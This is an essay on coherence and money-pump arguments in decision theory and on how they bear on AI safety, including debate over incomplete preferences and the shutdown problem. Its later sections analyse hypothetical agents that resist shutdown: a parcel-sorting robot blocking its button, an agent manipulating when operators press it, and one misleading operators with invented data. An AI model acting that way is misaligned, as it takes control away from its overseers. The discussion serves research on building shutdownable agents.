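One of Eckersley's proposals was to let an AI system leave some outcomes unranked, which violates completeness. Many AI safety researchers have regarded such gaps as a defect that a capable system would remove. Their reasoning, known as the coherence argument, has three steps:

1. If an agent violates one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, some series of choices, each allowed by its preferences, will leave it with something worse than it could have kept.
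2. Capable agents avoid such needless losses, so they satisfy the axioms.
3. An agent that satisfies the axioms chooses as if maximizing expected utility.

Only the last step is a theorem, proved by von Neumann and Morgenstern. Philosophers support the first step with money pumps, a different one for each axiom.

### Cyclic preferences

Gustafsson opens *Money-Pump Arguments* with a job offer from 1955. A professor holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. The dean could replace it with contract B, an associate professorship at $5,500, or contract C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because the better title is worth more to him than $500, but prefers C to A, because the extra $1,000 is worth more to him than the better title. He pays the dean $20 to replace A with C, another $20 to replace C with B, and a third $20 to replace B with A.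 He ends up with his original contract, $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the trades.

A professor who knows the dean's plan can do better. Anyone who accepts B will go on to buy A back, for a total of $60, and the professor would rather have C for $20. So the professor stops at C, having paid only for a contract that really is an improvement by the professor's lights. Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers, again announcing them all in advance:

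1. Pay $20 to keep A, which ends the negotiation.
2. Swap A for B at no charge, which also ends it.
3. Swap A for C at no charge, or keep A.

At the last offer, the professor would take C. Refusing the second offer therefore means getting C, so the professor would take B instead. Refusing the first offer means getting B, and the professor still prefers A to B after paying $20. The professor therefore pays at the first offer to keep a contract that refusing all three offers would have kept for free. If the preferences are robust enough, Gustafsson can lengthen the series until the agent pays more than $1,000,000.

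Foresight doesn't help here because the professor looks only at the options that remain. Gustafsson assumes that whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on parts of the decision tree that the agent can no longer reach. He calls this decision-tree separability. He also assumes that a set of preferences is irrational if it would force a needless loss in even one possible situation, however unlikely.

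An agent can violate transitivity without having a cycle of strict preferences. Suppose a coffee drinker can't taste the difference between one and two lumps of sugar, or between two and three, and is indifferent in both cases. The same person prefers three lumps to one and would pay more than 2 cents for the difference. Small payments turn these preferences into a cycle:

- Three lumps for 2 cents are better than one lump for nothing.
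- One lump for nothing is better than two lumps for 1 cent, because the payment breaks the tie.
- Two lumps for 1 cent are better than three lumps for 2 cents, for the same reason.

A preferential gap could survive such small payments, so the argument for full transitivity depends on completeness.

### The pump for completeness

The child at the ice cream counter prefers pistachio with a chocolate flake (A) to plain pistachio (A−) and has no preference between lemon (B) and either of them. Suppose the child starts with the flaked pistachio, and the seller offers to swap it for lemon, then the lemon for plain pistachio. The child's preferences allow both swaps, but accepting both leaves the child with A− instead of A. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a pump of this form in 1997.

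The child's preferences don't guarantee this result, because the child can refuse either swap without acting against any preference. The professor, by contrast, could avoid paying the dean only by turning down something the professor preferred. The scheme is also a poor one for the seller, who may end up just trading a lemon scoop for a flaked pistachio one.

Gustafsson accepts that this pump is "non-forcing" and constructs one that is harder to escape. It uses a principle of precaution: don't choose an option that might lead to something worse than the alternative and can't lead to anything better. Suppose the child has a plain pistachio scoop, and the gap between pistachio and lemon is wide enough that 20 cents either way doesn't close it. The seller announces four offers, and the child will hear the next one only after refusing the one before:

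1. Keep the pistachio for 10 cents.
2. Keep the pistachio for 20 cents.
3. Swap it for lemon at no charge.
4. Swap it for lemon for 10 cents, or keep it at no charge.

At the last offer, the child might choose either option. Refusing the free lemon could therefore lead to paying 10 cents for lemon, and it can't lead to anything the child likes better than free lemon, so the child would accept the third offer. The second offer is then a choice between pistachio for 20 cents and free lemon, and the child might choose either because they have no preference between the two. Refusing the first offer could therefore lead to paying 20 cents for pistachio, and it can't lead to anything the child likes better than paying 10 cents, so the child pays 10 cents for a scoop that was free.

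The whole argument here depends on separability, since it assumes that a child who has just refused free lemon might then pay for lemon. An agent that never accepted anything worse than what it had already turned down would escape both pumps.

### Independence and continuity

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of the coherence argument, gives a simple money-pump argument for independence in Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. As in Allais's examples, the agent prefers $1 million for sure to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The agent faces a coin toss that pays nothing on heads. On tails, it pays $1 million for sure if a switch is set to A, or gives a 90% chance of $5 million if the switch is set to B. Before the toss, the agent pays a penny to move the switch from A to B. If the coin lands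 tails, the agent pays another penny to move it back.

An agent with foresight would not pay the first penny, since it knows that it would undo the change. Gustafsson's version avoids this problem by starting the switch at B and offering to lock it there for a penny. The agent knows that it would move an unlocked switch to A if the coin lands tails, so without the lock it now has a 50% chance of $1 million. It prefers the 45% chance of $5 million, so it pays for the lock, although it could have had the same chance for free by leaving the switch alone.

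This pump works only against agents that reverse their preference when both options become less likely. The axiom in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem also rules out losing the preference altogether. To cover that case, Gustafsson has to assume completeness and transitivity.

For continuity, he imagines someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and either to sudden death, but won't accept any chance of death for the second bar. Such a person would pay the same fixed amount, say a penny, to remove a chance of death whether it was one in ten or one in a trillion. The person gets something for the penny, so there is no guaranteed loss, and the argument falls just short of being a money pump. It also assumes the other three axioms.

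### Why capable agents might be coherent

The coherence argument came into AI safety through the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro 2007) argues that self-improving AI systems will all tend toward the same basic design, which follows from von Neumann's work in economics. A system that can modify itself will look for and remove ways it loses resources without benefit. Omohundro's example is someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and so wastes a lot of time on taxi rides.

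Yudkowsky describes the theorems about expected utility as "multiple spotlights all shining on the same core mathematical structure". In one of his examples, a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible spends $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people. Moving the money would save more lives. If no such move is possible, we can find a price per life that fits the administrator's decisions, apart from complications with options too large for the budget. Nobody is trying to exploit the hospital, so incoherence can do harm even without dishonest traders.

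But this administrator started with a single goal. Yudkowsky extends the example to one who cares separately about children and elderly patients. If no reallocation would save more of one group without saving fewer of the other, the spending fits some exchange rate between the two. An administrator with no opinion about how many elderly patients one child is worth could still pick any allocation that meets this condition. Avoiding waste therefore doesn't require a preference about every trade-off beforehand.

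Yudkowsky also says that his demonstrations are not proofs, and that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation. He adds that a machine much more intelligent than us might still look coherent to us, because we would not notice its remaining mistakes. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still introduces the von Neumann–Morgenstern result as a "coherence theorem". It suggests that competition may select for agents that look like maximizers even if nobody designed them that way, but it treats the assumption of unlimited computation as a serious drawback of this picture.

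### What the cited theorems prove

In 2023 Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems*, argued that researchers had been citing theorems that don't exist. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley uses "coherence theorem" for a theorem stating that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximizing expected utility. He then goes through the results that people had cited:

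- The von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems are representation theorems. They begin with axioms about preferences and don't mention dominated strategies.
- Dutch book arguments do concern sure losses, but they restrict beliefs and leave preferences alone. Take someone who gives heads a probability of 0.6 and tails 0.7. This person would trade one apple for a promise of 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 on tails, because 0.6 · 0.8 + 0.7 · 0.8 = 1.04. The remedy is to fix the probabilities.
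- Cox's theorem shows that degrees of belief meeting certain axioms behave like probabilities. It, too, is silent on preferences.
- The complete class theorem does mention dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive.

That leaves the money pumps, whose conclusions depend on debatable premises such as separability. Thornley also finds that Omohundro's derivation overlooks completeness and continuity.

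The complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald proved, comes closest to what the coherence argument needs. Yudkowsky thinks it is probably the real argument for expected utility, though he says he doesn't know how to demonstrate it simply. For example, suppose a doctor doesn't know which of two diseases a patient has. Drug P adds 10 healthy years if the patient has the first disease and none if the patient has the second. Drug Q does the reverse, and drug R adds 4 years in either case.

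Tossing a coin between P and Q gives an average of 5 years whichever disease it is, so R is dominated. R is also never the best choice by expected value. If the first disease has probability p, P adds 10p years on average and Q adds 10(1 − p), and at least one of these is 5 or more. Now suppose R adds 6 years. No mixture of P and Q gives at least 6 years for both diseases, so R is no longer dominated. It is also the best choice for any p from 0.4 to 0.6.

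Under the general theorem, a strategy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the possible circumstances. The probabilities are derived, but the numbers of healthy years and the decision to value a coin toss at its average are assumed. If the doctor has a preferential gap between longer life and freedom from pain, there is no single number to enter for each drug and each disease. The theorem applies only to agents with complete preferences, so it can't show that an agent must have them.

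### The replies

Thornley posted *There are no coherence theorems* on the EA Forum and LessWrong, and it drew strong objections. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied on the EA Forum that one could just as well announce that "there are no voting impossibility theorems", point out that Arrow's conditions don't always hold, and accuse everyone who had ever mentioned the theorem of an error. Nuño Sempere, another commenter, answered that someone who wrote this would have a point. Arrow's theorem doesn't cover approval voting, in which people mark acceptable options without ranking them, and its generalizations don't cover procedures that use chance. Habryka said he had chosen the example for that reason. He thought people should discuss such exceptions without denying that the theorems exist.

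Habryka is right that the title overstates the case, since "coherence theorem" is a reasonable name for several of these results. But his comparison to Arrow's theorem also supports Thornley's main complaint. Saying that Arrow proved fair voting impossible, without giving the conditions, would mislead people about what voting procedures can do. Similarly, the claim that any agent without a utility function will suffer needless losses omits completeness, which is the condition a designer might want to give up.

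Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, offered a small theorem in which avoiding exploitation does imply a form of consistency. Suppose an agent can state, for any two possible worlds, how much it would pay to move from one to the other. If no round trip ever makes it pay a positive total, it can't strictly prefer world A to B, B to C, and C to A. Thornley replied that this rules out cycles but doesn't show that the agent maximizes expected utility. Shah had already pointed out that the theorem assumes completeness, because the agent names a price for every move. By the end they agreed about the mathematics and disagreed only about whether earlier authors had made a serious mistake. Shah held that such theorems can't establish a risk from AI without a separate argument that AI systems will have goals.

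Yudkowsky objected that Thornley had confused representation theorems with coherence theorems, and offered money pumps to justify the complete class theorem's assumptions of transitivity and completeness. In the first pump, an agent with cyclic preferences pays a penny for each step around the cycle. In the second, a pair of options that the agent can't compare completes such a cycle, since an agent without a preference wouldn't object to the swap. Thornley answered that the first pump establishes only acyclicity. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but has a preferential gap between A and C, violates transitivity without having a cycle. Thornley also argued against the second pump that an agent can object to a swap between options it doesn't rank if it remembers what it has given up.

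Yudkowsky then asked for a concrete example. He compared Thornley's argument to pointing at a rock, which no one can exploit because it has no preferences. Thornley replied that a rock is a bad example of incompleteness, since we can describe it as indifferent between everything. His own example was an arbitrarily powerful agent that prefers A to A− and has a gap between each of these and B. This meets the definition but doesn't show how such an agent would accomplish anything difficult, which seems to be what Yudkowsky wanted to know.

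Another commenter tried to exploit the agent with a gap between A and C. Given a choice between them, the agent will sometimes take C, then pay a penny to trade C for B and another to trade B for A. It ends up with A, which it could have chosen at the start, but is two cents poorer. Thornley answered that an agent that knew about the trades would foresee this and choose A at the start. The commenter observed that the agent would even pay a penny for A at the start to avoid the later offers, although it would sometimes choose C without those offers. In effect, it would pay to have fewer options. Thornley was inclined to call this irrational, though it isn't a dominated strategy. He also conceded that real AI systems may not know what trades are coming. In that case the pump works, and there may be some reason to expect advanced systems to have transitive preferences.

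Charlie Steiner also objected that an agent that escapes the pumps by remembering its past choices may have incomplete preferences internally but could come to look from the outside like an agent with complete ones. Lucius Bushnaq added that decision theory is concerned only with outward behavior. Thornley replied with the example of an agent that pays to trade vanilla for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. If the agent cares about flavors, it is wasting money and will probably stop, but if it cares about the sequence of trades, it is getting what it wants and will continue. To predict what the agent will do, we therefore need to know what its preferences are about, and we can't determine that from its trades so far.

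### Would AI systems avoid exploitation?

Even a perfect set of money pumps would show only that certain agents could suffer losses. Bales (2023), in *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, asks whether advanced AI systems would change to prevent such losses. Developers will work hard to make these systems competent, and competition will favor the more competent ones. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, these pressures should make systems less exploitable. Bales accepts this but doubts that the pressures would remove every violation of coherence.

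One reason is that being exploitable does no harm unless someone takes advantage of it. An exploiter has to know the system's preferences, want to use them, and have the right goods to trade. If the system's preferences about a rare mineral violate the axioms, only someone with access to the mineral can profit. Satisfying the axioms also gives little protection against a determined opponent, who can use false information, threats or superior knowledge of the stock market instead.

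Company boards provide some evidence for this view. Three directors who decide by majority vote can end up with circular preferences, as Condorcet's voters did, yet companies in highly competitive markets still let their boards vote. The comparison is limited because directors can notice a cycle and stop. A widely used AI system may also be an easier target than a board, because an exploiter could experiment on one copy until they found a cycle and then use the same trades on thousands of others.

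Avoiding exploitation also has drawbacks. The work of removing violations could instead go into improving the system in other ways, and choosing exactly as an expected-utility maximizer would is computationally intractable if the agent describes the world in enough detail. Bales also considers an AI system with cyclic preferences, which prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It designs a successor with the same preferences, except that the successor prefers A to C. The successor will pay to get A instead of C, which the designer considers a change for the worse, so removing the cycle is not a clear improvement from the designer's point of view.

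Bales concludes that the pressure probably pushes AI systems toward approximating agents that avoid exploitation, especially in situations that are common or where exploitation is a serious risk. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) similarly argues that an agent with limited resources does not always do best by trying to maximize expected utility. The direction of the pressure also depends on how developers train a system. *Absolutist AI* (2023), which discusses systems that treat certain actions as forbidden whatever the benefits, points out that the coherence argument assumes that reward depends only on the value of outcomes. If training also penalizes the forbidden actions themselves, a system that gave up its prohibitions to get better outcomes could lose reward.

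### The argument with its premises stated

To predict that a particular agent will become an expected-utility maximizer, someone has to defend at least these claims:

- The agent's preferences concern the things it trades, such as flavors or contracts, and not whole histories of trading.
- It will meet situations in which its violation of an axiom is costly, or its developers will train it in such situations.
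- When it chooses, it ignores the options it has already refused.
- Changing its preferences costs less than putting up with the losses or avoiding them in some other way.

For cyclic preferences over outcomes, the claims are often plausible. Omohundro's traveler wastes time on taxis even though no one is exploiting them, and any remedy that kept the cycle would require the traveler to act against a preference at some point. A designer should therefore expect cycles that matter in practice to disappear under training or self-modification. Violations of continuity, by contrast, never guarantee a loss. The standard violations of independence do allow a money pump, but only against agents that ignore their earlier reasons once the coin has landed.

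For preferential gaps, the argument depends mostly on the third claim. An agent that takes its earlier refusals into account can avoid the losses without going against any preference, so the losses alone give it no reason to fill in the gaps. Money pumps don't show whether such an agent could also be competent. When Habryka asked Thornley for a realistic case of a powerful and economically useful system with incomplete preferences, Thornley answered that he was working on it.

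## Giving up completeness and planning ahead

No single utility function fits an agent with preferential gaps, but a set of them can. The economist Robert Aumann began work on a theorem of this kind in 1962, dropping completeness and keeping the other von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, gave a precise proof, using a slightly stronger form of continuity. An agent meets their axioms if and only if there is a set U of utility functions such that, for any two lotteries X and Y,

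the agent weakly prefers X to Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y) for every function u in U.

When the functions disagree, the agent has a preferential gap. If one function is enough to represent the agent's preferences, they are complete and the ordinary theorem applies.

Suppose two functions describe the child at the ice cream counter, who likes both richness and freshness:

| Scoop | Richness | Freshness |
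|---|---|---|
| Flaked pistachio | 9 | 4 |
| Plain pistachio | 8 | 3 |
| Vanilla | 6 | 6 |
| Lemon | 4 | 10 |

Adding the flake raises pistachio's utility on both functions, so the child prefers flaked pistachio to plain. Lemon is fresher than the other three flavours but less rich, so the child has a gap between lemon and each of them. A ticket with an even chance of flaked pistachio or lemon has an expected utility of ½ · 9 + ½ · 4 = 6.5 for richness and ½ · 4 + ½ · 10 = 7 for freshness. Both are higher than vanilla's 6, so the child prefers the ticket to vanilla, despite having no preference between vanilla and either prize.

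In this theorem, some functions may rank two options equally even though the agent strictly prefers one. *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* (Evren, 2012) characterizes the preferences for which there is a compact set of continuous functions that all rank a preferred option strictly higher.

When the functions disagree, what the child takes depends on a choice rule, which neither theorem provides. The child's exposure to money pumps also depends on that rule.

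### Remembering what one turned down

Under Thornley's proposed rule, an agent never chooses an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. In the simple completeness pump, the seller offers to swap flaked pistachio for lemon and then lemon for plain pistachio. A child who follows the rule and accepts the first swap will refuse the second, because plain pistachio is worse than the flaked scoop they gave up.

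The longer pump, which made the child pay 10 cents for a scoop it could have had for free, fails too. The rule forbids paying for lemon after refusing it for free, so a child who reaches the last offer keeps the free pistachio. The rule also forbids paying 20 cents for the pistachio after refusing to pay 10. Refusing the first offer can therefore lead only to free lemon or free pistachio, and the child likes neither less than pistachio for 10 cents.

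The rule never makes an agent that plans ahead act against its preferences. Suppose the agent has turned down A, and only B and C remain. The rule forbids B because the agent prefers A to B, and the agent likes C even less than B. By transitivity, it also prefers A to C. Everything it could get by refusing A was therefore worse than A, and an agent that foresaw this would not have refused A.

The argument depends on the child foreseeing its later options. Suppose the child swaps the flaked pistachio for lemon, then drops the lemon, and the seller has only plain pistachio left. Plain pistachio and no ice cream are both worse than the flaked scoop, so the rule forbids both.

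Chance causes another problem. Suppose the child holds the ticket, and the seller will offer vanilla in exchange for whichever scoop it wins. The rule allows the swap in both cases, because the child has no preference between vanilla and either prize. But a child who would swap in both cases is certain to end up with vanilla, which is worse than the ticket. To avoid this, the child has to compare whole plans that specify what to do in every situation that might arise.

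### Petersen's theorems

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) proposes a rule for choosing among plans, called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, the agent rules out any available plan that it likes less than another, and any plan it considers exactly as good as one it has ruled out. It may follow any remaining plan that wasn't already worse than some alternative at an earlier point. In the simple pump, a child who has just accepted lemon could find both lemon and plain pistachio acceptable. But the plan that ends with plain pistachio was worse from the start than keeping the flaked scoop, so the child keeps the lemon.

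Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss and it never accepts a sure loss, or passes up a sure gain, when its preferences merely allow it to. The proofs assume that the agent has precise probabilities and preferences that stay the same over time, and that it faces finitely many plans. They don't require transitivity. It is enough that no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict preference.

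The results cover several ways of looking ahead:

- An agent that considers each choice in isolation can't be forced into a sure loss when no chance is involved, although it may still stumble into one.
- An agent that makes a new plan at every step is invulnerable if it follows Petersen's rule. When chance is involved, the probability of an event must not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. This excludes cases in which someone predicts the agent's choice and acts on the prediction.
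- An agent that predicts its own later choices and reasons backward from them is invulnerable even in those cases. Here the clause about earlier points is essential, because Petersen shows that the same reasoning without it can leave the agent with something worse than it could have had.

Gaps in an agent's preferences therefore don't by themselves make it pursue dominated strategies. But Petersen's rule violates Gustafsson's principle of decision-tree separability, because it takes account of options that are no longer available.

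### The case against resolute choice

Resolute choice, as the philosopher Edward McClennen named it in 1990, means making a plan and keeping to it, even when the agent would choose differently if it considered a later choice on its own. This is relatively easy for an agent that violates only completeness, by having a preferential gap, because keeping to the plan need not go against any preference. It is harder for an agent that violates independence. In the coin-toss money pump for that axiom, the agent must give up a sure $1 million that it now prefers to the gamble in order to carry out its original plan.

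In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson argues that a plan doesn't help even the child with the gap. Once the flaked pistachio is gone, the fact that the child could have kept it is "just a sunk cost".

He then asks where a child who ends up with plain pistachio went wrong. If the child's beliefs and preferences are rational, a series of choices can be irrational only if one of the choices is. The second swap gave up lemon, which the child doesn't prefer to plain pistachio, so the mistake must have been the first swap. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent does afterwards, so accepting lemon was irrational even for a child who then keeps it. This supports the principle of precaution that the longer pump uses.

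The conclusion is strange, since it requires the child to refuse lemon only because the seller will later make a bad offer, which the child could turn down. The comparison with sunk costs isn't very convincing either. We advise people to ignore sunk costs because those who don't tend to lose more, for instance by repairing a hopeless car again because the last repair was expensive. In the pump, the child loses by ignoring the past.

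Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, replies that a designer doesn't have to settle this dispute. Even if it is irrational for a preference between two options to depend on what happened in the past, a designer only needs resolute choice to be possible. It plainly is, because people can make plans and stick to them. If developers can train artificial agents to do the same, money pumps give those agents no reason to complete their preferences.

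Judging whole plans instead of single choices removes the money pump against incomplete preferences, but the designer has to assume that the agent will remember its plan and keep to it even when nothing in its current options favors doing so. Mechanism designers make a similar trade-off when they require honesty only to be a Bayesian equilibrium. They can then balance the budget, but they have to know what the participants believe. They also have to take the participants as they are, whereas an AI developer can try to train an agent to keep to its plans. Testing whether the training worked may be difficult because, until someone makes the right series of offers, an agent that abandons its plans may behave exactly like one that keeps them.

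### Committees with vetoes

An agent that is safe from losses might still gain something by completing its preferences. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, has argued on both sides of this question. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) defends incomplete preferences with the example of someone who won't trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse, but would trade either for a pizza with both toppings. We can describe this person as a committee of two, in which one member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and either can veto a trade.

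Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences without cycles, although it may need infinitely many members if there are infinitely many options. The functions in Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's theorem are much like the members of such a committee.

Wentworth's main real-world example is a financial market. It is very hard to extract free money from a market, but a market generally has no utility function. Whether it accepts a trade can depend on how wealth is distributed among the traders, and those who would lose from a redistribution won't agree to it. He concludes that competition gives systems a reason to avoid cycles in their preferences but no comparable reason to fill in gaps.

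Wentworth takes having no preference to mean keeping what one has, whereas Thornley takes it to mean sometimes choosing one option and sometimes the other. A child who followed Wentworth's veto rule would avoid the simple pump by never giving up the flaked pistachio. But suppose the child starts with plain pistachio and can swap it for lemon, then swap the lemon for flaked pistachio. The richness member vetoes the first swap, so the child is left with plain pistachio.

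*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (Soares, 2023) retells a conversation in which Nate Soares raised this kind of problem with Wentworth. Suppose Alice and Bob will receive one of two offers, with equal probability. In one, Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1. In the other, Bob gains $1,000,000 and Alice loses $1. If each vetoes any offer that costs them money, they get nothing. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, each has an expected gain of almost $500,000. Soares expects capable agents to find such agreements. In the dialogue, Wentworth partly accepts this but maintains that many existing systems, from bacteria to financial markets, avoid losses without taking every gain.

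### Trading across a gap

Wentworth and David Lorell later used similar reasoning against incomplete preferences in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). As Wentworth summarizes the argument in *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, an agent can commit itself to trading in both directions across a gap in its preferences, so that the trades cancel out except for an improvement on one side.

Suppose the child will receive either plain pistachio or lemon, with equal chances. If it is plain pistachio, the seller will offer to swap it for lemon. If it is lemon, the seller will offer flaked pistachio. The child has four plans:

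| Plan | Result | Richness | Freshness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | Half plain pistachio, half lemon | 6 | 6.5 |
| Accept only lemon | Always lemon | 4 | 10 |
| Accept only flaked pistachio | Half plain, half flaked pistachio | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| Accept both swaps | Half lemon, half flaked pistachio | 6.5 | 7 |

Accepting both swaps is better than refusing both, according to either function, because the chance of lemon is still one half and flaked pistachio has replaced plain. If the child had an 80% chance of starting with plain pistachio and a 20% chance of starting with lemon, they could get a similar improvement by accepting the swap to lemon only a quarter of the time. The chance of lemon would stay at 20%, and the child would have a 20% chance of getting flaked pistachio instead of plain.

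A child who accepts both swaps chooses lemon over plain pistachio, and chooses flaked pistachio over lemon. To an observer, this looks like a complete ranking of the three.

The argument works only if the agent may be offered trades in both directions and knows roughly how likely each offer is. The agent must also care about its overall chances in the way that independence requires. Finally, it must commit itself before it knows which offer it will get, because neither swap is an improvement on its own. The ability to keep to a plan, which protects an agent from money pumps, therefore also lets it profit from trading across gaps in its preferences.

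Such trades would defeat the purpose of a shutdown button. Let lemon stand for outcomes in which someone presses the button and pistachio for outcomes in which nobody does. An agent that accepted both swaps would cause someone to press the button in some cases and prevent it in others. The overall chance of shutdown would be the same, but the operators would no longer decide when to shut the agent down.

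### How much of a gap survives

Petersen uses "trammelling" to mean that repeated choices shrink the set of options an agent is willing to choose. He argues that this doesn't happen when the agent knows what choices it may face, because it picks a plan at the start and any undominated plan is acceptable. He compares such an agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone to the water.

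In the comments on Petersen's post, Wentworth objected that this only moves the problem to the beginning. Once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves as if its preferences were complete, and for a shutdown button, its behavior is what matters. In the example with four plans, Petersen can point out that three remain acceptable, so the child hasn't settled on one ranking. But Petersen's rule excludes only the plan of refusing both swaps, which is the one the operators of a shutdown button would want. Petersen agreed that having several acceptable plans isn't enough to make an agent shutdownable, and said that Thornley's proposal adds further conditions to ensure shutdownability.

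Petersen acknowledges that unforeseen options can close some gaps. Suppose the child gives up flaked pistachio for lemon, and the seller then unexpectedly offers plain pistachio. The child now has to keep the lemon to avoid ending up with something worse than the flaked scoop, so the gap between lemon and plain pistachio no longer affects the choice here.

Petersen proves a limit to this. Suppose all the options fall into classes, and the agent can compare any two options in the same class but never two from different classes. Then, however many new options appear, the agent can still choose among at least as many options as there are classes, roughly the best one in each. The proof assumes transitive preferences and leaves out chance events.

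Many ordinary gaps don't allow this sorting. If the child prefers five scoops of pistachio to lemon, the child can compare one scoop with five and five scoops with lemon, but not one scoop with lemon. The limit applies to gaps that no improvement can close. Thornley proposes training agents to have such gaps between runs of different lengths, so that no benefit would make them prefer a later shutdown to an earlier one.

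Such gaps also matter for Thornley's reply to Wentworth. Resisting shutdown normally uses time, energy or computing power. Suppose each swap makes the resulting scoop slightly worse, and no improvement in pistachio can make up for any loss in lemon. Accepting both swaps then gives the child slightly worse lemon half the time, so accepting both is no longer better than refusing both. Thornley also argued that an agent that doesn't resist could make good use of the resources it saves, whenever shutdown comes. He therefore wants to train agents to strictly prefer not resisting in such cases. Trading across gaps might create new preferences, but he argued that it wouldn't reverse this one. He wasn't yet confident that he had worked everything out.

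One commenter doubted that an agent always gives something up by resisting. The agent may have spare time, and misleading its operators with invented data may be easier than collecting real data. The commenter also pointed out that if trading across the gap is merely no improvement, the agent can leave the button alone but has no reason to.

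## What a utility function tells us about an agent, and whether language models have one

Even if money-pump arguments showed that every capable agent satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and so maximizes expected utility, we would still know very little about how such an agent behaves. The axioms don't restrict what its utility function is about.

Any policy, meaning a rule that determines the agent's action after every possible history, maximizes some utility function. Shah shows this in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* by defining a function that gives 1 point for each step at which the agent does what the policy prescribes and 0 for any other step. No agent can earn more than 1 point per step, so the policy maximizes this function. The construction works equally well for a chess champion and for a robot whose motors follow a list of random numbers. Similarly,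 in economics, Zambrano (2005) showed that an observer who knows nothing about an agent's payoffs or beliefs can explain any sequence of actions as utility maximization.

### A robot that always allows shutdown

Consider a robot that sorts one parcel a minute for ten minutes, unless someone presses its shutdown button, in which case it shuts down at once. Counting points per step doesn't quite work here, because the robot's runs differ in length. Suppose someone presses the button at the start of the fourth minute. The robot has 3 points and gets a fourth for shutting down. If it blocks the button instead, it gets nothing for that minute, but it may then collect 6 more points by going back to sorting, for a total of 9. (This assumes that the policy prescribes sorting after a blocked press.)

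The remedy is to assign utility to whole trajectories, with 1 if the robot follows its policy at every step and 0 otherwise. The robot then gets 1 for following its policy whether or not anyone presses the button, and 0 if it blocks a press. Its preferences satisfy all four axioms, including completeness, and it sorts parcels and shuts down when its operators want it to. It has no reason to encourage or discourage a press, since it expects a utility of 1 either way.

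So the axioms alone can't rule out a useful agent that always allows shutdown. But the construction doesn't help an engineer build one. To write down the function, the engineer must already know what the robot should do in every situation, and training may produce a robot with a different function. A robot that valued only the number of sorted parcels would also satisfy the axioms, and it would block the button.

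The same freedom lets us explain away apparent violations. Allais's choices, for example, fit a utility function if we distinguish between ending up with nothing after turning down a sure $2,400 and ending up with nothing in a gamble that would probably have failed anyway. Suppose the first of these outcomes has utility −1, the second 0, $2,400 has utility 1, and $2,500 has utility 1.04. The sure $2,400 then beats the first lottery, which has an expected utility of 0.33 · 1.04 + 0.66 · 1 − 0.01 · 1 = 0.9932. The 33% chance of $2,500 also beats the 34% chance of $2,400, by 0.3432 to 0.34.

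### Describing outcomes more narrowly

The axioms become more restrictive once we decide in advance which outcomes count as the same. John Wentworth and David Lorell do this in *A simple toy coherence theorem*, where an agent moves through a deterministic world and only the state of the world at some final time has value.

Suppose a robot can go from any room to any other in one step, and its policy is always to stay where it is. If this policy is optimal, the kitchen must be at least as good as the hall, because the robot stays in the kitchen when it could go to the hall. The hall must also be at least as good as the kitchen, because the robot stays there when it could go to the kitchen. The same holds for every pair of rooms, so all rooms must be equally good, which makes every policy optimal.

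In general, suppose the agent can move to A or B from either of two states at the same time step, and it picks A from one and B from the other. If its policy is optimal, the final states it reaches from A and from B must have the same value. If a chain of such equalities links all the final states, the policy can be optimal only for the trivial goal, which values them all equally. Otherwise, we can find unequal values that make it optimal. The proof doesn't involve traders or exploiters, and it extends to approximately optimal agents.

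Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their proof depends on restricting rewards to final states. If we can also choose rewards for earlier steps, any policy is optimal for some nontrivial rewards. They answer constructions like Shah's by saying that coherence concerns utility "over some specific stuff", not over anything. They also note that the proof fails if the agent is uncertain about the current state of the world, as nearly every real agent is.

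We can apply their theorem to the robot that sorts parcels. Suppose a final state records only how many parcels the robot has sorted. If the button is pressed after three parcels, the robot can shut down or block the button and go on to ten, and it shuts down. If the button isn't pressed, the robot can switch itself off at three or go on to ten, and it goes on. It has chosen three over ten in one case and ten over three in the other, so the theorem implies that it can't care whether it sorts three parcels or ten.

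Now let the final state also record whether someone pressed the button. The robot prefers three parcels to ten after a press and ten to three otherwise, which is consistent. The robot therefore looks incoherent only if we leave the button out of the description, and its operators have every reason to put it in. (An agent that cares about the button might also try to influence whether anyone presses it, which is a separate problem.)

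### Whether training favors simple goals

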